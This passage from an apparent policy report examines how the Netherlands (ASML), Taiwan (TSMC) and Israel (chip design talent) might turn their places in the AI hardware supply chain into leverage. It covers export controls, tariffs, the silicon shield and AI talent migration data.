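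*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that party leaders needed to include all three measures. It says the negotiated text again gives allies 150 days but keeps the softer rule on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to repair restricted machines. Five days later, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that the measure affecting ASML might still be postponed until the following year.

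### The Dutch refusal

Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma took their objections to Washington. In June, Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill during the trip on which the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership. The cabinet hoped that presenting itself as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that existing restrictions were enough, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

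The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied this, and Gore-Langton notes that nobody has published evidence for the accusation. Sjoerdsma told reporters afterwards that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026).

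The Dutch government's criticism grew stronger in November. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026), Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went far too far. Sjoerdsma also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. The government does not object to controls in principle, but it wants to decide each licence case by case and agree any wider rules voluntarily with other countries.

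The Dutch government also sought help from the EU, arguing that the bill would affect the whole bloc. Sjoerdsma raised it with other EU trade ministers in Brussels on 30 November. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch position after the meeting, and The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026) reports the message as "agreed not imposed". Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, was among the critics who argued that the bill could erode European trust in American technology policy.

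Sjoerdsma said after the Brussels meeting that ministers had discussed the importance of a joint European response "if it comes to that". The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows tariffs and limits on trade in services or access to public contracts in such cases. Sjoerdsma's remark was much milder than a threat to use it. Using it would require a qualified majority of member states to agree that coercion had taken place, and many of them sell far more to the United States than ASML sells to China. That week Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". Sjoerdsma then decided to skip a trade mission accompanying the Dutch royal visit to Qatar and fly to Washington to lobby Congress again, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

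### What a halt would cost each side

China has been one of ASML's largest markets. According to NL Times, ASML earned €27 billion there over the past three years, and China accounted for between 26 and 36 per cent of its revenue each year. In 2025 the share was 33 per cent of a total of €32.7 billion, with the other €22 billion or so coming from Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other markets. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026.

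That fall is partly due to growth elsewhere. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year. If China accounted for a fifth of that quarter's sales, a complete halt to sales there would have cost ASML about €2.3 billion in revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in annual sales is at risk.

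ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Despite these large losses, ASML would remain very profitable, and customers expanding their AI chip factories might buy some of the machines.

How much Dutch export controls hurt China depends mainly on whether they cover maintenance. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them at first. More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, and without maintenance the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. That estimate is rough, because Chinese engineers would try to do the repairs themselves and might partly succeed.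 Gore-Langton warns that stopping maintenance could also stall a large part of world chip production, since many countries buy the simple chips that Chinese factories make.

Could the Netherlands use this dependence to win something from Beijing? Under the credibility condition from the previous section, a target gives way if the chance of a cutoff times the loss from it (*p* × *L*) exceeds the cost of meeting the demand (*D*). That assumes that meeting the demand ends the danger. If Washington might impose the cutoff anyway, with probability *q*, the condition becomes

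(p − q) × L > D

Suppose *L* is 100 and *p* is 60 per cent. If Beijing trusts the Netherlands to keep servicing the machines in return for a concession, *q* is zero and it should accept any demand that involves a loss of less than 60. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington will stop the servicing even after a concession, *q* is 50 per cent and it should accept only demands that involve a loss of less than 10. Dutch leverage over China therefore depends on the Netherlands being free to keep supplying it, and the MATCH Act would remove most of that freedom.

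The same reasoning explains the Dutch refusal. ASML loses Chinese sales under Dutch law if the Netherlands matches the American rules, and under American law if it refuses. The financial difference is small, so the ultimatum gives the Netherlands little economic reason to comply, and complying might expose it to more of China's retaliation.

The Netherlands would gain only the power to issue the licences itself, subject to US oversight. The House substitute lets US agencies lift their controls for a country that adopts equivalent ones, but requires them to reimpose the controls within 60 days if they find that the country has materially weakened its rules, including through how it handles licences.

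ASML argues that tighter limits would push China to develop its own machines faster. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned against frustrating a country so completely that it doubles or triples its efforts. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument. Chinese firms reported spending more on research after earlier American controls, which supports ASML's claim, but they are already trying hard to replace its machines, and continued sales help their factories improve. The sponsors' case for tighter limits is stronger on servicing, where China has fewer substitutes ready, than on new DUV machines, which it has already stockpiled.

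### Nexperia

The Netherlands tried using state power more directly in 2025, in its dispute with China over Nexperia. The company, based in Nijmegen, sells transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on an American trade blacklist since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which included Nexperia.

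A day later the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, made the first use of a 1952 law on the supply of goods. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions, such as moving production or technology abroad, but it did not nationalise Nexperia. The government said it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving assets and knowledge out of Europe. In early October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed control of nearly all the shares with an administrator.

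China answered on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70 per cent of its chips in southern China. Although the Dutch government had authority over the headquarters, Beijing had authority over a factory that the company could not quickly replace. Carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks. In a truce at the end of October, the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and China began to allow some exports. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November, but the court's measures against the chief executive stayed in force.

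Accounts differ on whether the Netherlands acted on its own judgement. Karremans denied any American pressure, but court records show that US officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption from the blacklist. These accounts could both be true, since the government had its own reasons for concern and also knew what would satisfy Washington. The United States and China settled the most damaging part of the dispute between themselves.

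### A veto or an instruction?

The Netherlands can stop any ASML shipment that leaves Veldhoven. People who call ASML Europe's trump card assume that the country has a veto over advanced chip-making, and the best evidence for this is the EUV decision of 2019. American officials could not block that sale under their own rules, so it depended on a Dutch licence. Some writers propose using this power against the United States, but no Dutch government has yet done so, and none of the restrictions in the table went against American wishes.

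The United States asked for most of the Dutch restrictions since 2019 or had already imposed similar ones. This record better fits the opposite reading, that the Netherlands carries out decisions made in Washington. But the MATCH Act is hard to explain on that reading, because Congress would not need to threaten the Netherlands if the Dutch government simply followed instructions. The Dutch rules of 2023 came almost a year after the American ones, left out some machines that Washington wanted to cover and did not stop ASML from servicing equipment in China. American officials repeatedly asked for more than they got during the three years in which ASML earned €27 billion there.

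The Netherlands has therefore been able to delay and narrow American requests and keep control of licensing, but it has not had a veto. ASML's sales to China continued in the meantime. The Netherlands has gained money and a limited say over trade rules, but no say over how American developers train, test or release AI models. The Dutch government has not publicly asked for such a say in return for its cooperation.

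## Taiwan's chip factories

Lithography machines are of little use without a company that can run them well, and TSMC runs them better than anyone else. It earned about 70 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in late 2025, and most estimates put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90 per cent. Unlike ASML, TSMC has no monopoly, because Samsung and Intel can also make leading-edge chips, but a customer would need a year or more to switch to either.

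### What a foundry sells

A foundry sells capacity on particular manufacturing processes, with names such as "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" that once described the size of a feature on the chip but now only label successive generations. A customer designs its chip for one process, using rules and tested building blocks that TSMC supplies for it. That design will not work in a Samsung factory, so switching foundries means redoing much of the physical layout and testing it again.

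Customers also stay with TSMC because of its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Engineers raise yield by finding and fixing small faults over many thousands of wafers. TSMC gets the most orders, so it has the most wafers to learn from, and a rival with the same Dutch machines starts with a lower yield.

Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's initial capital in 1987 and still owns about 6 per cent of the shares, which gives it a seat on the board but not control. Foreign investors own most of the shares.

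### Why packaging is a separate bottleneck

Advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, uses different equipment in different buildings, and it can run short even when fabrication does not. Nvidia's largest processor dies (single chips cut from a wafer) measure about 800 square millimetres, and a standard wafer holds around 60 of them. A recent accelerator joins two such dies and eight stacks of memory on a base of about 2,700 square millimetres, and only about 13 of these bases fit on a wafer. If every die worked, one wafer of processors would supply about 30 accelerators, which would need more than two wafers' worth of packaging. Faulty dies lower that ratio, and larger packages raise it.

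TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to do so again in 2025, but customers still wanted more. Packaging is likely to stop being a bottleneck sooner than chipmaking, because packaging plants are cheaper and quicker to build than chip factories, and companies such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States already do some of the work. For now, though, packaging is harder to move out of Taiwan. TSMC made its first Arizona wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

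### The share going abroad

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips and has begun to contribute to profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The company planned to start installing equipment in the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027, and was preparing the site for a fourth. The Arizona fabs are behind TSMC's newest process in Taiwan, where it has made 2-nanometre chips since late 2025.

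In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to an earlier US commitment of $165 billion. James (2026), in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, reports that the money will pay for at least four more 2-nanometre fabs as well as packaging plants. Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, puts the planned total at twelve fabs and a research centre, and finds investors more worried about profit margins than about the cost. TSMC can afford the investment, as its net income in the second quarter was $22 billion (Deng 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*).

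When TSMC planned six fabs in Arizona, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that about 30 per cent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would eventually be there. Four of the six were to make chips at that level. Four more of the same size would raise Arizona's share to about 46 per cent (60 parts in 130 instead of 30 in 100) if TSMC added nothing in Taiwan beyond its earlier plans.

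TSMC's expansion in the United States will probably bring the US share of the chip market to less than the 50 per cent President Trump predicted in July, because TSMC is still building in Taiwan. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, responded that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that the United States could never build as many, according to TechNews 科技新報's *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

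Japan and Germany matter much less for making the most advanced chips. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, makes older types of chips, though in February 2026 the company told the Japanese government that it planned to make 3-nanometre chips at its second plant there. The Dresden plant, which TSMC co-owns with three European chip companies, will mainly make chips for carmakers and industry, using processes several generations old.

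### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan's government wants TSMC's newest process to stay on the island, but it has changed how strictly it requires this more than once. In November, Taipei Times (2024) described a legal limit under which chips made abroad had to be at least one generation behind those made at home. Two months later, then economy minister J. W. Kuo said that TSMC could decide whether to make 2-nanometre chips in the United States. The Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* treated this as the end of the policy.

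The limit on overseas chip production returned within months. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed an "N-1" rule, which keeps overseas plants one generation behind the newest process (N), and gave it a firmer basis in Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, earlier regulations had not explicitly required such controls on manufacturing processes, which suggests that the old limit depended a good deal on how officials handled applications to invest abroad. According to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025), the government was considering a stricter "N-2" rule in December 2025 that would keep overseas plants two generations behind.

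The effect of either rule depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's A16 process is a version of its 2-nanometre process that delivers power through the back of the chip. If A16 is a new generation, the second Arizona fab can make 3-nanometre chips in 2027 and still comply with N-2. If it is only a variant, making those chips then would break the rule, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* explains. Officials could therefore tighten or loosen the limit without amending the rule.

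It is unclear how much difference the rule makes. TSMC does most of its research in Taiwan and has commercial reasons to start each new process near the engineers who developed it. The rule probably delays Arizona by a year or two at most, and that delay might have happened anyway. But it gives the government a formal reason to refuse if Washington asks for the newest process immediately.

### The export-control list and South Africa

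Taiwan also keeps a list of strategic high-tech goods and of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a permit. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC. US rules had already stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei for almost five years, so the listing mostly backed an existing American restriction with Taiwanese law. A separate list of "core critical technologies" covers manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres and below and some advanced packaging. Passing secrets about these technologies to a foreign power is punishable by up to 12 years in prison.

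Taiwan's government has tried only once to restrict chip exports to put pressure on another country in a dispute of its own. South Africa, which has diplomatic relations with Beijing, had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria, and had reclassified it as a trade office. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that in 60 days it would start requiring permits to export 47 types of product, mostly chips, to South Africa. South Africa asked for talks, and its foreign ministry pointed out that South Africa supplies palladium and related metals that chipmakers need. Taiwan suspended the measure two days after announcing it, before South Africa had agreed to leave the office where it was.

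The credibility condition, *p* × *L* > *D*, helps to explain the result. The loss from a cut-off (*L*) was small, because South Africa has no large chip designers that depend on TSMC and could buy most of what it needs through distributors elsewhere. The harm from giving in (*D*) was large, because reversing the decision would have angered Beijing. The conversation that Taiwan got may have been all it could reasonably expect.

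The countries with a large *L* are the United States, Japan and the big European economies. Taiwan relies on them for trade, and on the United States for weapons, so a threat to cut them off would be hard to believe. Taiwan could punish small customers with little harm to itself, but they do not need it much.

### The 2026 trade terms with Washington

Taiwan negotiated with the United States on two tracks, one for goods in general and one for chips. Under a memorandum signed in January, Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion in direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan promised a further $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the memorandum set no timetable, and Focus Taiwan noted that it was unclear whether the total included the $165 billion that TSMC had already promised.

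A trade agreement followed in February. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce 99 per cent of its tariff barriers and to buy more American goods, including $44.4 billion of liquefied natural gas and crude oil by 2029. In return, the United States would charge 15 per cent on Taiwanese goods or its normal duty, whichever is higher, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The normal duty is the "most favoured nation" rate that applies to most trading partners.

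The US Supreme Court then struck down the legal basis for these tariffs, and Washington has been rebuilding them under other laws.

| Date | Measure | Duty on most Taiwanese goods |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariff | 20%, plus the normal duty |
| February 2026 | Trade agreement | 15%, or the normal duty if higher |
| February to July 2026 | Temporary tariff after the court's ruling | 10%, plus the normal duty |
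| Since July 2026 | Tariff over imports made with forced labour | 10% including the normal duty; 2,231 products exempt |
| Proposed November 2026 | Tariff over excess manufacturing capacity | Up to 15% including the normal duty; 25% if talks fail |

The last of these is not final. Washington is taking comments until 5 January 2027 and will open a hearing on 25 January, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). In justifying the proposal, US officials listed Taiwan's state-led research, industrial clusters and repeated plans to support high-tech manufacturing among its unreasonable practices, according to 張's *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣* (2026). Those are largely the policies that built the chip industry Washington now wants to attract, although the proposal would exempt chips.

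Taiwan has also been slow to do its part. In July, its planned tariff cuts for American cars were still stuck in the legislature, according to *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* (Shu, 2026).

Taiwan's chips apparently did not win it a better general tariff rate than economies with nothing like TSMC. Japan, South Korea, the EU and Switzerland would all face the same 15 per cent ceiling as Taiwan, and Singapore only 10 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Taiwan's cabinet presents parity with its competitors as the achievement, which is fair, since Taiwan's rate had been 20 per cent.

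### Tariffs on the chips themselves

More than 70 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the United States are chips, computers and related products, so the second track matters more. Since January 2026, the United States has charged a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced processors on national-security grounds, under a law known as Section 232, but chips for American data centres are exempt. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of the year with little or no duty paid.

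This exemption is the clearest benefit Taiwan's exporters get from American dependence, and Taiwan did not have to threaten anyone to get it. Taxing the accelerators would raise costs for the American companies building AI data centres. A study for an American technology trade association, which opposes the duty, estimated that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs (cited in Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). An American government review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July and was still unpublished in late August.

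Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in September that a wider chip tariff was coming and that companies producing in the United States would not pay it (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). On 26 November Taiwan's cabinet said Washington had still not issued the tariff.

The January memorandum fixes in advance how that tariff would treat Taiwanese companies. While a company is building new US capacity, it may import 2.5 times that capacity free of the duty. Once it has finished, it may import 1.5 times. Suppose a company sells *S* wafers a year in the United States and builds plants there that can make *C*. During construction it can bring in 2.5 × *C* free of duty. Afterwards it makes *C* locally and imports 1.5 × *C*, which again adds up to 2.5 × *C*. To avoid the duty on all its sales it therefore needs

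2.5 × C ≥ S, or C ≥ 0.4 × S

The new US plants must be able to make 40 per cent of what the company sells in the United States. In January, Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the country, which Cheng called impossible. The quota is less demanding than that aim because it counts only sales to American customers, and a company that falls short pays a reduced rate on the excess instead of losing access.

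At the time of the deal, American officials expected TSMC to build at least four more Arizona plants, according to Transport Topics' *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*. Six months later TSMC promised to build them. It has plenty of American customers and strong demand, so it might have built some of them without pressure. In September Lutnick said he expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion in US chip investments, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

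### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan hope that the factories will bring something more valuable than tariff relief. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from a Chinese attack. The argument needs four premises:

1. Other countries need chips that only Taiwan can make in quantity, and could not replace them for years.
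2. A war or a blockade would stop the factories.
3. The loss would be so great that the United States and its allies would act to prevent an attack, and China would suffer too.
4. China's leaders know this and give it enough weight to hold back.

The first two premises are well supported. Fabs run day and night on imported gases, chemicals and spare parts, and on electricity generated mostly from imported fuel, so a blockade could stop them without an attack on the fabs themselves. The third premise is strong for the United States but has become weaker for China. US export controls already prevent TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and China accounts for only about a tenth of TSMC's revenue. China would still lose many ordinary chips, along with much of its foreign trade.

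There is very little public evidence for or against the fourth premise. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it had not invaded before TSMC became important either, and an amphibious invasion would be dangerous with or without the chip factories.

One objection is that valuable factories invite an attack. The usual reply is that an invader could not use them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. If he is right, China would gain little by capturing the factories, but it might still want to deny them to others. If China makes more of its own chips while American AI companies still depend on Taiwan, stopping the factories would hurt the United States more than China, which could look like an advantage in a conflict.

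Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries instead that the US need for chips could draw the country into a war. A defender of the shield could accept this, since the shield is supposed to work by drawing the United States in. But Americans who agree with Goldstein have a reason to want chips from outside Taiwan.

That leads to the objection that moving production abroad weakens the shield. In the demand model from earlier in the report, if TSMC makes 90 per cent of leading-edge chips, all of them in Taiwan, and customers find switching hard, losing Taiwan makes these chips ten times as expensive. With 30 per cent of that capacity in Arizona, the loss falls to 63 per cent of world supply and the cost rises to 2.7 times its original level. With 46 per cent there, the cost roughly doubles. Liu and Turobov's distinction applies here, because the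 shield depends only on what happens on Taiwan's territory. A TSMC fab in Phoenix earns money for a company headquartered in Taiwan but gives nobody a reason to defend the island.

Taiwanese officials point to the 16 plants and the N-1 rule, and they have a reasonable case for the next few years. Most of the Arizona fabs are not built yet, and the finished ones rely on Taiwan for research, experienced engineers and much of the packaging, so the calculation understates the damage. This argument will weaken as Arizona gains its own packaging plants and research centre. Another answer is that the shield was never worth maximising. Glenn Tiffert of Stanford's Hoover Institution argues in Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026) that Taiwan should avoid relying too heavily on chips and expand production with trusted partners abroad. Refusing American requests to build there might also lose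 Taiwan more in goodwill than it would gain from keeping the US more dependent on it.

Finally, a cut-off would hurt Taiwan first. Chips dominate its exports and TSMC dominates its stock market, and its government would lose revenue within weeks, while customers could draw on their inventories and keep using the accelerators they already own. This is a good reason to doubt that Taiwan would ever stop shipments on purpose. The shield could still work, because an attack would stop the factories without any decision by Taiwan.

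But that reply assumes an attack that stops the factories. China could instead impose customs inspections on ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan while letting chips out and fuel in, which would give Taiwan's customers little reason to intervene. The shield offers much less protection against such gradual pressure. Taiwan does not seem to be relying on it alone. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes an effort to build up a drone industry as a further deterrent.

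### Chips and a say in AI rules

None of these gains concerns how companies train, test or release AI models. USTR's account of the February agreement covers car safety standards, cheese names and fishing crews in detail but lists no commitment on AI rules by either side. The January memorandum mentions AI as something Taiwanese companies will help build in the United States. Taiwan also has few other places to raise AI rules, since China keeps it out of United Nations bodies.

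TSMC helps to enforce one important set of American AI rules. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made die, apparently obtained through another Chinese company, inside a Huawei accelerator. The United States told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it issued a rule that made foundries presume that any sufficiently advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company was involved. The rule makes TSMC responsible for checking who is behind an order and how many transistors the chip has. Taiwan's government could in principle ask to help write such rules, because they work only if a factory in Taiwan applies them. But TSMC would probably comply anyway, if only to avoid a large American fine.

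Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that middle powers could use their positions in the supply chain to secure access to the best models, and cites Taiwan's early investment in chips as a successful bet. The first test of this strategy came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most capable models. Taiwan got no exemption, although TSMC makes the chips those models run on.

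## Skilled people and who employs them

TSMC is a Taiwanese company, but the Israeli engineers whose work is closest to frontier AI are employed by American companies. Israel's position therefore rests mainly on the engineers being in the country. Whether their skills give Israel any influence depends on who decides what they work on and who would be harmed if they stopped.

### Israel's chip design centres

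Nvidia's Israeli business began as Mellanox, which made equipment for linking servers in supercomputers. Nvidia bought it in 2020 for $6.9 billion. By mid-2025 networking brought in more than that in a single quarter and made up 16 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CTech's *Nvidia's Israeli network*. CTech guesses that the Israeli teams account for closer to a fifth, because they also work on central processors, chips for robots and AI software. Nvidia had about 2,000 employees in Israel at the time of the purchase, according to Calcalist, and more than 6,000 by July 2026, according to Globes' *Nvidia inaugurates expanded Beersheva R&D center*. It plans a campus in the north for over 10,000, with construction starting in 2027 (Ynet's *Nvidia doubles down on its 'second home' Israel*).

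Gilad Shainer, who runs Nvidia's networking business, said in Globes' *Nvidia's advantage is in connectivity born in Israel* that each processor's link carried 400 gigabits a second in the Hopper generation and 800 in its successor, Blackwell, and would carry 1,600 in Rubin. Spectrum-XGS, a newer Israeli product, connects data centres in different cities so they can work as one, which helps developers that cannot get enough electricity at a single site.

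Shainer also claimed that a customer who saves 10 per cent by buying a rival's parts could lose 20 per cent of its computing power. He has an obvious interest in that claim, and Broadcom and others sell competing network chips. A factory can make a finished design without further work from its designers, so if the Israeli teams stopped tomorrow, Nvidia would lose its next generations of networking chips but not the current one.

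Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Annapurna's engineers in Israel and Texas design Amazon's Trainium accelerators, on which Anthropic trains some of its models. Intel has designed processors in Haifa since 1974, including several generations of its main PC chips. In 2019 it bought the Israeli AI chip company Habana Labs for about $2 billion, but Habana's Gaudi accelerators missed a modest sales target of $500 million in 2024. Google also designs server chips in Israel.

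The American parent companies own the resulting designs and decide where to sell them. The Israeli government's one relevant tool is the conditions it attaches to grants. Companies that accept grants from the Israel Innovation Authority need its approval to transfer the resulting know-how abroad and must usually pay a fee. A foreign company that pays for its own research in Israel has no such obligation.

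Israeli engineers help design AI hardware, but this has not guaranteed Israel access to it. The US rule of January 2025, since abandoned, would have limited Israel's purchases of accelerators whose networking Israeli engineers had designed. Israeli developers such as AI21 and Decart still train their models on servers abroad, according to Globes.

China supplied none of Mellanox's engineers, but it won a firmer promise from Nvidia over the purchase of the company because Nvidia wanted to sell in China. China's competition regulator approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and in September 2025 it accused Nvidia of breaking that condition.

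Israel benefits from salaries, taxes and repeated sales of its companies, including Deci and Run:ai, which Nvidia bought for more than $1 billion combined. These gains are large for a small economy, but they are economic rather than political.

### Counting AI talent

For years the usual source on where AI researchers come from was the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2024. It sampled researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. In the 2022 edition, 47 per cent of the sample had first degrees from China, but only 28 per cent worked there, while 42 per cent worked in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment checked on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been working in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there.

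Newer sources cover more people and define talent more loosely:

- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a count by the data company Zeki of "top AI authors and inventors" outside China, identified from published research, datasets and models. The United States alone has 220,520 of them, so "top" is generous.
- The same report uses LinkedIn data on members with AI skills or jobs. The OECD's AI observatory publishes migration figures from LinkedIn as well.
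- *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), from the Berlin think tank Interface, covers 1.6 million people. A language model sorts them into people who are merely familiar with AI, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. The country of a person's first degree stands in for nationality, which is reasonable because OECD data show that only 8 per cent of bachelor's students in member countries study abroad.
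- The consultancy BCG (2026) counts each country's share of the top 2,000 researchers, along with leading institutions and LinkedIn job titles. It does not adjust for population, so small states score low by design.

The table gives the Stanford HAI figures for 2025. Its charts leave out Taiwan.

| State | Top AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 people | Net movement over the year | AI talent as share of LinkedIn members | Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members |
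|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 5,190 | 52.0 | −23 | 2.10% | Not listed |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | −31 | 1.82% | +1.36 |
| Netherlands | 13,960 | 77.6 | −22 | 1.05% | Not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 28.4 | +31 | Not listed | +4.40 |

Stanford HAI reports net movement as a twelve-month average, and the table shows that average multiplied by twelve to give a yearly figure. The changes are small. Israel lost fewer than one in 200 of its authors and inventors, while the UAE gained about one in 100.

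Singapore gains skilled people in LinkedIn's data and loses them in Zeki's. Both could be right, because LinkedIn's data includes engineers who move there to work for banks, while Zeki's covers people closer to research.

Pal and colleagues count 6.94 AI professionals per 1,000 people in Singapore, the most of any country, and 3.10 in Israel. Israel's AI workforce is unusually specialised, with 23 per cent in the researcher and engineer tier, according to an earlier brief from Interface. The Netherlands has the highest density of such people in the EU.

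Year-on-year changes in these data may be unreliable. Science|Business (2026) reports, from Interface's figures, that the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 87 per cent in the Netherlands in 2025 and fell by 45 per cent in France. France is very unlikely to have lost nearly half of them in a year, so changes in the underlying profiles, or in how the model sorted them, probably explain part of both figures.

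All these measures also miss most of the people who make Taiwan and the Netherlands important. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and few of them publish AI papers.

### Policies that move people

Israel's problem since the Hamas attack of October 2023 has been skilled people leaving. The Innovation Authority counted 8,300 technology workers who left for a year or more between that month and July 2024, about 2 per cent of the industry's workforce. Total emigration rose from about 55,000 people in 2023 to about 83,000 in 2024. Nvidia kept growing in Israel throughout this period. When one of its engineers transfers from Yokneam to California, Israel loses a skilled worker but the company is barely affected.

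Singapore and the UAE recruit skilled people from abroad. Since 2023 Singapore has offered people earning at least S$30,000 a month a five-year work pass, which lets them work for several employers at once. It also has strong universities, and researchers in the country contributed to six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

The Emirates offer ten-year "golden" visas and have founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which gives its students full scholarships. A third of the AI workforce in the Emirates took their first degree in India, according to Pal and colleagues. Most of these recruits do not have Emirati citizenship to keep them there if they get a better offer elsewhere.

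The Netherlands has been tightening rules that affect skilled foreigners while its largest technology company asks for more of them. Employers may pay staff recruited abroad up to 30 per cent of their salary tax-free for five years, but under a law passed in 2024 the limit falls to 27 per cent in January 2027. A 2024 bill would have required universities to justify teaching existing degrees in languages other than Dutch. The government dropped that requirement in 2025, but universities have cut some English-taught places themselves.

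In early 2024 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not hire the people it needed. About 40 per cent of its Dutch workforce was foreign. ASML had leverage over the government, which within months promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and technical education around Eindhoven.

Taiwan relies on prohibitions. In 2021 its labour ministry told recruitment sites to remove advertisements for jobs in China. People who work on government-funded core technologies need approval to travel to China. In March 2025 investigators announced cases against eleven Chinese companies suspected of poaching engineers, including SMIC, which allegedly used a front company registered in Samoa.

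These laws are harder to use against friendly countries. When Lo Wei-jen, a retired TSMC senior vice-president, joined Intel in 2025, TSMC sued and prosecutors opened an investigation. But Taiwan has no general ban on working for an American rival and could not easily bear the consequences of one.

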